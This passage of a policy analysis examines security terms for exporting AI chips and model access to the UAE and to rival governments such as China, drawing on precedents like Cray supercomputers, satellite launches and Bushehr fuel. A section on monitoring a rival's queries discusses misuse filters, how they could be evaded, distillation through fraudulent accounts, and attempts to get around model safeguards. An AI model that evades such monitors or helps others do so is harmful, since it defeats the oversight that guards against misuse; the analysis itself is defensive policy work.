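G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027, which gives BIS another chance to respond to a breach. The approval ends unless BIS extends it, so the default favours the supplier. A refusal would also cause only limited disruption, because Microsoft, OpenAI and the other approved American companies could keep importing chips for their own use in the UAE.

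But the date will affect only future purchases and transfers. Until then G42 can buy without a numerical limit, so it has a reason to order early if it expects a refusal. Besides defining a US company, BIS should do three things to learn more from the deadline:

- It should count a random sample of the chips and review the largest customers' accounts.
- It should decide whether any failure is serious enough to end the approval, and tell G42 before the inspection.
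- If G42 passes, BIS should renew for a fixed period, so that another review follows.

If BIS renews without an inspection, or leaves "U.S. company" undefined, other Gulf states will reasonably conclude that such deadlines are negotiable.

### How the partner gains leverage

A partner can acquire ways to punish the supplier while the supplier is losing ways to punish it. The UAE already has three.

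The UAE's most obvious leverage is its money. BIS's July notice in the Federal Register valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. The UAE could not withdraw all of that quickly without large losses, but it could delay new projects, and the companies waiting for the money would complain to Washington.

Military help, which BIS gave as one reason for the July rule, is harder for the United States to replace during a war. An American official considering suspending G42's chips over a breach would now have to weigh whether the UAE might reduce its cooperation against Iran. A breach clause that leaves every response to officials' discretion would be weakest in that situation. It would be safer to make the first response automatic, such as pausing shipments until the operator answers an inspector's questions, and reserve discretion for severe penalties.

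The third source is possession of the site. If Microsoft and OpenAI come to depend on Emirati data centers, a suspension would interrupt their customers' services as well as G42's, so the companies could lobby for leniency. They could reduce this dependence by keeping enough capacity elsewhere to move important customers within days, though idle chips are expensive.

The United States keeps some leverage, mainly through its control of new chips and of the models it hosts. Almost all of the planned Abu Dhabi campus is unbuilt, so a threat to stop chip deliveries would still be serious in December 2026. It would be much less serious once the campus was full.

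### The Iranian strikes of 2026

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon said the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water used to fight the fires caused more damage (Fortune, 2026). The Uptime Institute, a data center research body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, citing Amazon's support for the US military.

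Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are separate data centers that can back each other up. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at the same time, so the standard backup plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Those plans are designed for a local accident, such as a fire or power cut, but an enemy can hit several sites at once.

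The damage lasted far longer than an ordinary outage. In mid-September, more than six months after the strikes, Amazon announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of the UAE zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes permanent data losses in both countries. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copies of data they could still reach. Amazon was replacing the damaged equipment and promised an update "in the coming months", but gave no date for full service.

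The war also changed the economics of building in the Gulf. According to a model that Just Security described, developers in the UAE took an average of about 22 months before the war to connect a 100-megawatt data center, compared with about two years in the United States. The model's wartime estimate added a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5% of capital spending a year. With those changes, returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States.

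The delay alone would raise the Emirati figure to 28 months and remove the country's speed advantage. The insurance would add about $190 million a year for the full Stargate gigawatt, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its capital cost. Just Security called these assumptions relatively conservative, but the course of the war is unpredictable. Microsoft still plans to expand in the region, so the extra risk has not deterred every investor.

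### Terms for war and seizure

A supplier's security terms can limit the data lost in a missile strike by requiring the operator to keep copies of important data in another country, beyond the range of the same attack. Some Gulf customers will object because they want their data to stay in their own country. They could choose a friendly state in advance to host the copies and keep them encrypted.

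War also makes cheating easier to hide. After a strike, an operator could report 350 chips as destroyed and sell them, and an inspector would have trouble proving otherwise. Location signals wouldn't show what happened, because a burned chip and a stolen, disconnected chip both stop sending them. The terms should require the operator to list the serial numbers in each damaged hall, keep the wreckage until an inspector has seen it, and get approval for replacements.

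Many commercial contracts excuse a party from its duties during a war. Drafters should limit that excuse to duties the fighting makes impossible to perform. An operator may be unable to admit inspectors for a month, but it can usually still report who is using the surviving chips. If the UAE moves sensitive computing underground, the right to inspect those sites should be in the agreement before construction begins, since the military may not grant it later.

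The supplier has fewer options if the host government seizes the data center. The terms can define seizure to include expelling the operator's staff or taking over the administrator accounts, as well as sending in soldiers. They can then require providers to withdraw their keys and exporters to stop deliveries on the day of a seizure. A clear automatic response might deter a government that still wants American technology.

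Cutting off OpenAI's weights or Microsoft's cloud would not stop a government that had seized 35,000 working chips from running its own models on them until they wore out. The supplier can limit that loss only beforehand, by restricting how many chips are in the country at any time.

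## What has been tried when the recipient was a rival

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have good reasons to keep Washington satisfied. China has fewer, but American companies have sold it AI chips and supercomputers and have paid it to launch their satellites, each time under security terms. Two other cases are useful, although the buyer was not quite a rival of the seller. India bought an American supercomputer in the 1980s while it was close to the Soviet Union, and Iran bought reactor fuel from Russia while other governments feared that Iran wanted nuclear weapons.

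| Case | What the recipient got | Who had custody | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 sales to China | Chips | The Chinese buyer | Laboratory tests before export, then the buyer's own customer records |
| American models online | Answers, mostly through disguised accounts | The American provider | Checks on accounts and ownership |
| Cray supercomputer in New Delhi | One computer | An Indian weather centre, under US security | A gatekeeper at the machine |
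| Satellite launches from China | Payment for the launch | The American satellite maker | American guards and monitors |
| Bushehr reactor | Uranium fuel | Iran, until it returned the spent fuel | International inspectors |

### Chips for China

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, for the Chinese market. The US government restricted it in April 2025 and began licensing it that summer. In August the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that no regulation yet required the payment and that Nvidia had earned nothing from H20 sales in China that quarter. Nvidia told investors in a filing quoted by Capital Brief that it had not shipped any H20s under its August licences.

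A revenue share doesn't control who uses a chip. It may weaken the controls, because the government gives up its share each time it refuses a sale.

Beijing was reluctant too. American lawmakers had recently proposed making exported chips report their location when, at the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had hidden tracking or shutdown features. Nvidia denied that it did. Beijing treated the possibility of a monitoring system as a threat, whereas G42 volunteered to test one.

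On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the more powerful H200, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) recalls. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the conditions in January:

- The exporter must show that the sale won't delay American orders. The computing power it sends to China in a given chip may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers in the same chip.
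- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment in the United States.
- Neither the buyer nor its remote users may be military or military-intelligence bodies or companies on the Entity List.
- The buyer must describe its physical security and its customer checks, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places.
- A buyer that rents out its chips may not pass weights trained on them to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission.

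The testing requirement also helps the government collect money. Nvidia's chips mostly come from Taiwan, so an H200 has to enter the United States for its test before it goes to China. The day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of similar chips, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the administration taxed the chips as imports.

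BIS published for China the kind of conditions it kept confidential for G42 and Humain. The clause on trained weights has no known equivalent in the Gulf, but it would be very hard to enforce because nothing in a finished model's weights shows which chips trained it. Chinese cloud companies also publish models for anyone to download. Read literally, the clause would require Alibaba to get BIS's permission before publishing a model it had trained on H200s, but nobody could recall the files if Alibaba published without it.

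The buyer's custody of the chips weakens all the conditions. The laboratory examines the chips only before they leave. BIS promises to confirm the exporter's certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but its officers can't inspect a building in China without Chinese cooperation. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined whether BIS had made post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong, and gave BIS 60 days to produce a plan for acting on the audit's recommendations.

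In February 2026 the administration was willing to let ByteDance buy H200s, but Nvidia, the seller, had not accepted the customer checks as drafted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026).

The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing then required most of them to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that those chips were to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H200s would draw 70 megawatts before counting cooling or the rest of the servers.

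### The chip trade in December 2026

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them. Its next forecast includes no such sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If an H200 costs about $30,000, the quarter's sales came to about 80,000 chips, fewer than one company's full allowance.

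The H200 remains the most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" on China's effort to build its own chips. He thought those chips were probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

The sales have not really tested the security conditions. No public audit shows whether the buyers kept their promises, and the trade may have ended before BIS could find out. The sales do show that threatening to stop deliveries gives a supplier little leverage if the buyer's own government is holding the chips at the border. Humain would suffer if Nvidia stopped shipping, but Beijing had already been discouraging the purchases.

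Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad. The latest rules were prompted by the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose Nvidia purchases C4ADS traced. Megaspeed provided computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, and US officials suspect it of diverting chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and checked its sites in June 2025 with help from Singapore's police. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month.

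Bessent complained in November 2026 that Commerce had been late to restrict Megaspeed. Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. An automatic first response to a breach would therefore be as useful with a rival as in the Gulf.

The administration responded with the November rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wrote the rule to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions, though it also credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

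Morrison Foerster points out that BIS counts linked data centers together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several buildings. Operators that already exceed it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for American companies.

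The threshold for renting is about 760 H200s, while ByteDance's allowance for buying could be about 130 times larger. A supplier worried about control might have allowed more renting than buying, because rented chips stay in the custody of someone outside China.

### Barring Chinese users from American models

American developers have mostly refused to sell China access to their models. OpenAI has never included China among its supported countries, and in July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from there. Microsoft kept offering OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese customers from data centers outside China, so a customer's access depended on which company's terms it signed.

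In September 2025, Anthropic closed a different gap by barring any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported countries. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore therefore can't use Claude, though a Singaporean company can. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

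The rule resembles BIS's headquarters test for chip buyers, but a company can apply it faster and without proving a crime. It still depends on customers telling the truth. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. By those figures, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which could easily be mistaken for a busy programmer's normal use.

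Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic closed the group's accounts after finding them.

These failures are serious, but they are easier to contain than a lost shipment of chips, because Anthropic could close the accounts.

The bans aren't evidence of how a Chinese customer would behave with authorized access. A ministry that cheated could lose its approved account, whereas a developer using 24,000 false accounts has already broken the rules. Nobody appears to have tried giving a Chinese government body supervised access to a leading American model.

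At their Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both sides, apart from the Trump administration's preference for "super intelligence". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House expected the next exchange by November. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw the steps as useful because working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

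In November Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls. They are due to meet again in mid-December. Nothing public from either summit gives one country access to the other's models or a right to inspect its data centers.

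### Supercomputers under supervision

The United States used to send people to monitor computers it sold to buyers it didn't trust with them. In 1987 it agreed to sell India a Cray supercomputer, the first such sale to a non-Western country with close ties to the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

India had asked for a two-processor Cray supercomputer, the XMP-24, but the US government would release only the single-processor XMP-14. India's government told parliament that the smaller machine met its needs (Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987)).

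The Cray computer went to a weather centre in New Delhi and stayed under direct US security until 1994 (Martin and Raghuram, *Fray over Cray*, 1996). A US-appointed gatekeeper kept a strict watch on who came in and what the machine processed. According to Geospatial World, India's space agency badly needed a faster computer because its own took 12 to 18 hours to process one airborne radar image, but the gatekeeper effectively put the Cray out of reach.

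Supervision therefore seems to have kept the machine in use only for its agreed purpose. It also gave India a reason to build its own supercomputers, and a new state computing centre finished its first in 1991. By 1996 Cray was back in India trying to sell much more advanced models.

IBM accepted a similar arrangement for a weather supercomputer in China. The export licence required a US citizen to check the logs, which recorded every program that ran. The Next Platform interviewed Christidis, the IBM employee who checked them and whose findings went into quarterly reports.

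Both machines had one main owner and one narrow purpose, so a log entry for anything other than a weather forecast would stand out. An AI data center may have thousands of customers, and the log of a company training a shopping assistant could look much like that of a company training a model for the military. To tell them apart, the inspector would have to know what data each customer used, which is what customers most want to keep private.

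Supervising every export on site was too expensive. Inspectors instead visited a sample of computers after delivery to confirm where each one was and, as far as practical, how its owner used it, according to GAO's 2000 report *Export Controls*.

The Commerce Department had to check all 390 high-performance computers that American companies exported to certain countries in fiscal year 1998. It checked only 104, and almost two-thirds of the other 286 had gone to China. The department reported to Congress that every result was favourable, but another check, still unfinished, had found that two computers might have gone to a military user, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999).

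If two of the 390 had been diverted, a random sample of 104 would have missed both more than half the time. The actual sample wasn't random, because China accepted visits only under an arrangement made in June 1998, and Commerce considered it futile to ask about earlier deliveries. A supplier that wants to inspect chips in China should therefore get the right to do so in writing before it ships any.

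Criminal penalties came too late to undo a sale. In 1998 IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and paid an $8.5 million fine over computers that had already gone to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

The US also loosened its safeguards as computers improved. Officials at first opposed sending a supercomputer to a secret military site in Israel because Americans could not have visited the site. They later raised the speed at which a computer needed a security plan, so the same machine no longer needed one (Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*). GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the government had based an earlier relaxation on a Stanford study that lacked evidence for its claim that such computers were uncontrollable. Raising a threshold can make sense when everybody can buy the older machines, but officials should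 decide separately whether a buyer has become more trustworthy.

Washington later tried an approved list in China much like the one it now uses for the UAE. Under the Validated End User programme, vetted Chinese companies could receive certain goods without a licence or a post-shipment check. The companies agreed to visits by US officials, but the Commerce Department had no agreement with the Chinese government to allow those visits, according to eWeek's *GAO Seeks Suspension of High-Tech Export Program*. Without one, the companies' consent gave little assurance, because the government could refuse the inspectors visas.

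### Satellites on Chinese rockets

In the 1990s American companies sent satellites to China because Chinese launches were cheap. The hardware was sensitive, so a 1988 agreement between the two governments let Americans control access to each satellite until launch. Defense Department monitors were supposed to watch the preparations, but some launches in the mid-1990s had no monitors.

The worst harm came from advice about the rockets. In January 1995 a Chinese rocket exploded while carrying a satellite built by the American manufacturer Hughes. Hughes investigated and told the Chinese what was wrong with the rocket's nose cone. The company had cleared its findings with the Commerce Department but had no licence from the State Department, which controlled help with rockets.

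A second rocket, carrying a satellite built by Loral, crashed in February 1996. Insurers wanted an outside review before they would cover more launches, so Loral led a committee of engineers, including some from Hughes. The committee suspected a different part of the guidance system from the one the Chinese had focused on. Loral sent a draft of the committee's report to China before the State Department had approved it.

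A House select committee under Representative Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that the advice had improved the reliability of Chinese rockets and could help China's missiles, which use similar technology. Stanford scholars disputed several of its findings that year, and outsiders still can't tell how much the advice helped. The legal breach was clearer. Loral settled with the State Department for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, settled for $32 million in 2003.

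Both companies wanted their next satellite to reach orbit, and the quickest way was to help the people launching it. Neither had any obvious wish to arm China. An engineer at an American company in Abu Dhabi could have the same motive for helping a customer whose training run keeps failing. Explaining the failure is good service, but it may also teach the customer how leading developers train their models, and the guards at the data center's inner door would not notice.

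Congress responded in 1998 by returning satellites to the State Department's control, requiring monitors at launches, and requiring a separate license for investigating a failed launch. A drafter could still copy these terms. An AI agreement could, for example, treat repair advice and help with training as exports that each need their own approval.

The hardware wasn't perfectly guarded either. After the 1996 crash, Loral never recovered two circuit boards that the satellite used to decode its commands. The Defense Department thought the risk was small because the crash had probably destroyed the boards. If a missile hit an American data center, the same problem would arise on a much larger scale.

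A satellite is in some ways easier to guard than a set of model weights. It spends a few weeks in the country before launch, while weights may stay in a data center for years. A thief who gets access to the weights for an hour can also copy them and leave the original in place.

### Fuel for Bushehr

Russia completed a nuclear power station at Bushehr, on Iran's Gulf coast, that a German company had abandoned after the 1979 revolution. Many governments feared that Iran would use the plant to help make nuclear weapons. A power reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which Iran could extract from the used fuel. In February 2005 Russia and Iran agreed that Russia would supply the fuel and take it back after use.

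Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sealed the first fuel at the Russian factory. Russia delivered 82 tonnes between December 2007 and January 2008, after delaying for months in a dispute over payment. Iran began loading the reactor in August 2010.

The physical properties of fuel make these terms easier to enforce than most:

- The reactor holds 163 large fuel assemblies, so an inspector can count them individually.
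- The operator has to shut the reactor down to remove any, which outsiders would notice.
- Used fuel is dangerously radioactive and hard to move in secret.
- The reactor needs new fuel every year or two, so Russia can withhold the next load.

The United States also eventually supported the arrangement. President George W. Bush argued in December 2007 that Iran had no need to enrich uranium if Russia was supplying it. Iran enriched uranium anyway, at sites the fuel agreement didn't cover. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, according to the IAEA. China's chip industry presents a similar difficulty, since terms on imported H200s don't apply to Huawei's chips.

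The promise to return the fuel is harder to judge, because used fuel has to cool for several years before anyone can transport it, and by 2025 there was little public evidence that any had gone back to Russia. Meanwhile, the material that worried other governments stayed in Iran under inspection.

API access is the closest AI equivalent to a steady supply of fuel, because the customer has to keep going back to the supplier. Weights are a poor match because running a model doesn't use it up, so its holder never needs a second delivery. Iran couldn't have kept the spent fuel it returned, but a data center can return every drive a supplier sent and still have a perfect copy of the weights. Such copies cost almost nothing to make, and inspectors can't count them.

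## Adapting the terms to a rival government

American officials wrote many of the Gulf terms to keep China out. If the Chinese government were the recipient, some would make no sense, and others would work only if Beijing enforced them against itself. The answers below use China as the example, but most of the reasons apply to any rival that controls its own territory and has an AI industry.

### The Gulf terms one by one

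| Gulf term | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware removal | No | China makes the equipment that the term bans and won't strip it from its own networks |
| Hosting | Only outside China | The Chinese state would control the building, the power supply and the police |
| American operator | Only outside China | Chinese authorities could detain or expel the operator's staff and take over its accounts |
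| Customer checks | Yes, with a new purpose | The supplier can still choose which agencies get accounts, but it can't see where they send the answers |
| Weight custody | Yes, if the weights stay abroad | The developer can guard its own machines without Chinese help |
| Inspection | Only at the supplier's end | Beijing can refuse visas, but it can't stop a provider from reading its own logs |
| Penalties | Only those that need no court | Beijing can forbid a fine or an arbitration award, but not the closing of an account |
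| US ownership | No | A ministry has no shares to sell, and Beijing could block the sale of a state company |

The terms on custody of model weights, customer checks and account closure would still work for China, because an American provider can carry them out on its own machines. The terms on hosting and operation would work only if the machines stayed outside China. This would be the reverse of the Gulf arrangement, because the UAE and Saudi Arabia wanted data centers on their own soil.

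Customer checks would change the most. In Abu Dhabi, they are meant to detect hidden Chinese customers. If the customer were openly Chinese, the provider would instead need to know which agency was asking and for what purpose. It could verify that a request came from a health ministry's account, but not that the ministry kept the answer to itself. Drafters should assume that anything one Chinese agency receives can reach the others, including the armed forces, and offer only what they could tolerate the military having.

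The July 2026 rule for the UAE is only a partly useful model for a rival government. It approved the whole Emirati government at once, whereas a list for China should name individual agencies and state what each may do. The Federal Register notice also lets purchasers and intermediaries stay off the list in transactions under the STA exception. For a rival, the list should include every contractor and reseller involved with the account.

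The expiry date on G42's approval is worth copying. If an approval lapses after six months unless officials renew it, they can end it without announcing a punishment. That matters more with China than with the UAE, because a public punishment invites retaliation.

### Three designs

A supplier could serve a rival government in three ways. It could run the model on machines in its own country and answer requests remotely, run the model at a hub in a third country such as the UAE, or send the model to China inside sealed hardware, which is built to run the model without letting the hardware's owner read the weights.

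| | API from the United States | Hub in the UAE | Sealed hardware in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could copy the weights | The provider's insiders, or a hacker | The same people, plus the operator or the Emirati state if it defeated the protections | The Chinese state, if its engineers broke the seal |
| Who could read the requests | The provider, and the US government through it | The provider, and perhaps the operator or the Emirati state | Nobody outside China, unless the device reports them |
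| Who could cut the service | The provider, Washington or Beijing | The same three, plus the UAE or anyone who could bomb the site | Only Beijing, unless the device needs renewed permission from abroad |

#### API access from the supplier's territory

API access leaves the supplier with the most control, as the June 2026 order restricting two of Anthropic's models showed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. without specific details of the security concern, and the company announced that day that it was disabling both models.

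American developers choose to bar Chinese users, so a deal could begin with a change to one developer's terms of service. It is less clear whether Washington could add its own conditions. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), remote access by foreigners has historically fallen outside export controls on dual-use (civil and military) technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June order, arguing partly that it exceeded the government's powers.

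The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another legal basis, which is that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop something that export law already controls. The essay in Harvard Law Review objects that the June letter targeted whole models and named no controlled items. A narrower condition, such as a ban on helping Chinese agencies design advanced chips, would fit Rozenshtein's theory better. Washington could also avoid the question by having the developer accept the conditions in a contract.

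#### A hub in a third country

A hub might appeal to Beijing because a third government would stand between it and Washington. But the UAE could protect Chinese users from an American cut-off only if it could keep the model running without American permission. To do that, it would need the decryption keys, and whoever holds the keys can probably copy the weights. If the American provider keeps the keys, Washington can still order it to cut off Chinese users, and China gains almost nothing over using an API.

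The UAE's neutrality is also doubtful, because it depends on the United States for its chips. China would have to worry about both Emirati and American officials reading its requests, and the United States would have to worry about a second country's staff, police and air defences. A hub makes more sense for an international body with several member governments, none of which could alone seize the site or read the traffic, but no such body exists.

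Export rules would limit what China could own at the hub, since the licence requirement for chips also applies to Chinese companies abroad, as Mondaq notes. The hub also could not easily pass its older chips on to China. The January 2026 policy that eased H200 sales covers only exports from the United States, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, so a shipment from Abu Dhabi would still face a presumption of denial.

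#### Sealed hardware in the rival's territory

Sealed hardware would give China a model that Washington could neither monitor nor withdraw, which the other two designs can't do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a series of proposals from 2025, describes processors with a secure unit that enforces agreed rules for their use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says a developer could place its model on such devices under another state's control, giving that state "irrevocable private black box access", and get safeguards in return. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents the same arrangement as a way to preserve a balance of power, because a state that already had the leading model would have less to fear from the state that built it.

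The seal would have to hold against Chinese state engineers with physical possession and no deadline, who could ruin as many devices as they liked while learning how to open one. If they had a 2% chance of succeeding each month, the chance that they would have a copy of the weights within two years would be about 38%:

chance of a break within 24 months = 1 − 0.98^24 ≈ 0.38

The 2% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. Published attacks on confidential computing suggest that it would not be close to zero with current chips. The developer could limit the damage by loading only an older model, but that would reassure China less.

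China would have doubts about the device too. Its regulator has already questioned Nvidia about hidden tracking and shutdown features in an ordinary chip. Chinese engineers would want to study a sealed processor's design before trusting it with government secrets, and what they learned would help them break it. Requiring fresh permission from America every few hours would reassure the supplier, but it would also make access revocable, and the main reason to choose this design was that access would be irrevocable.

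### Hidden queries and misuse monitoring

A government's questions can be as sensitive as its documents. If a Chinese grid operator asks an American model to find flaws in its control software, the request contains the software and perhaps the flaws. A trade ministry that tests its arguments on the model before a negotiation reveals its position.

The provider has reason to read those requests, because without records it might never learn that an approved agency had found a way to get help with hacking. Anthropic keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards and shut down successful attacks. It admits that this policy hurts it with customers, and it suspects that no provider can yet make a model fully resistant to such attempts.

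If a Chinese agency sent 100,000 requests a day, a 30-day retention rule would keep 3 million of them on American servers at any time. Beijing would almost certainly refuse that for sensitive work. A drafter could reduce this disagreement in a few ways, but each has a drawback.

An automatic filter could examine every request and keep only those it flagged. Suppose that China sent 100,000 requests a day, that one of them was misuse, and that the filter caught 90% of misuse but also flagged 0.1% of innocent requests. The provider would open about 101 requests a day, of which roughly 100 would be innocent. China would suspect that the filter was designed to select interesting requests. If China could inspect the filter, it would learn how to evade it.

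The two governments could instead encrypt the flagged requests so that opening one requires a key from each side. The contract could pause the account automatically whenever China withheld its key. The two-key rule would stop American analysts from browsing the requests, and China could protect a secret by accepting a temporary loss of service. The pause would have to be long enough to deter China, or it would withhold its key after every real attack and wait for service to resume.

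A supplier can also reduce what it needs to monitor by offering narrower models. A model that only predicts protein shapes or only translates text is less useful to an attacker than a general one, so the supplier could track the volume and timing of requests and leave most of the content unread.

Chinese agencies would probably send routine questions to the American model and keep secret ones for Chinese models. The supplier could then monitor the traffic without much objection, but it would see only the questions Beijing was willing to reveal.

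Sealed hardware settles the conflict in China's favour. The developer could build the filter into the device, but outsiders would not know when a user had bypassed it and could not repair it without China's consent.

### Training an imitation on the outputs

A customer can benefit permanently from a model without having its weights. It can save the model's answers and train its own model to produce similar ones, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the method as common and legitimate when a developer uses it to make smaller, cheaper versions of its own models. The company accused three Chinese developers of using it on Claude through false accounts.

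Whether Chinese developers gained much from this is disputed. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the allegations unproven and argues that companies with intellectual property complaints should sue instead of relying on national security powers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job notices and government documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' output. Because this evidence doesn't come from an American developer, it is hard to doubt that the practice is widespread, but the review doesn't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without this training.

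A limit on the number of requests would do little to stop an approved customer from imitating the model. A ministry with 5,000 staff who each sent 20 requests a day would take 160 days of ordinary work to match the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint. A cap low enough to prevent imitation would make the service almost useless to the ministry.

The provider would do better to examine the customer's prompts. Civil servants tend to ask about their jobs, while someone collecting training data may send thousands of similar prompts that cover many skills evenly. The provider can also show only the model's final answers and withhold its step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Both measures would slow someone trying to copy the model, but a patient customer could still collect the staff's genuine questions and the model's answers. A clause forbidding China to train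 on them would be nearly impossible to enforce in a Chinese laboratory.

An access deal might add little to this risk, because Chinese developers can apparently already reach American models through false accounts, and the provider would know about and watch an official one. The deal could add more risk if it covered a model that the developer hasn't released to the public, because an official account could then be the imitator's only source. Drafters could therefore limit China to models that are already on general sale.

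Sealed hardware would be the worst design for preventing imitation of the model, because the Chinese state could query it continuously without anyone seeing the pattern. The device could enforce a daily limit, but a limit high enough to serve a whole government would also allow enough queries to imitate the model.

### The case for giving a rival access

Most writing on this subject falls under "benefit sharing". *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines this as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's benefits. The report, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, deals mainly with poorer countries but also considers rivals. It suggests that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position, Washington might offer competitors restricted and conditional access to reassure them that their basic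 economic and security interests would survive.

The reassurance is supposed to make a rival government less tempted to steal the model or to cut corners in a race to match it. A government that expects a share of the benefits has less to lose from finishing second. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a race to build AI far beyond human ability as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that everyone held back and races only because it expects the others to race. If that is right, a gesture of good faith that requires a real sacrifice could change what the other side expects. But the paper argues for cooperation in general and doesn't show that access to a model would be a strong enough gesture.

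Belfield (2025) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that rivals are likely to fear that the United States would use advanced AI to undermine their security, their sovereignty or the stability of their regimes. His remedy, however, is to bring American allies into a joint project, and he counts shared access among the project's drawbacks for Washington. An API account would do little to ease rivals' fear, because the United States could still use a better model against China.

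Beijing shows signs of something like this fear. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that China promotes open AI in public but worries in private about a closed American model that it can't use. Access for defensive work, such as finding flaws in Chinese hospitals' software, might be valuable in a negotiation. But the same model can also find flaws for attackers, and American hospitals run much of the same software.

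Governments have shared protective technology with rivals before. Dennis and colleagues cite the satellite-tracking data that the United States gives other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in orbit. That precedent supports narrow access better than general access, because a collision warning has little other use.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several proposals to give AI technology or resources to states that join a safety treaty. These proposals mostly target countries behind the frontier, which have more to gain from joining than China does. The United States could still offer China access in exchange for something specific, such as prompt reports of AI accidents or joint tests of a dangerous capability. It would then benefit from the deal even if China kept competing.

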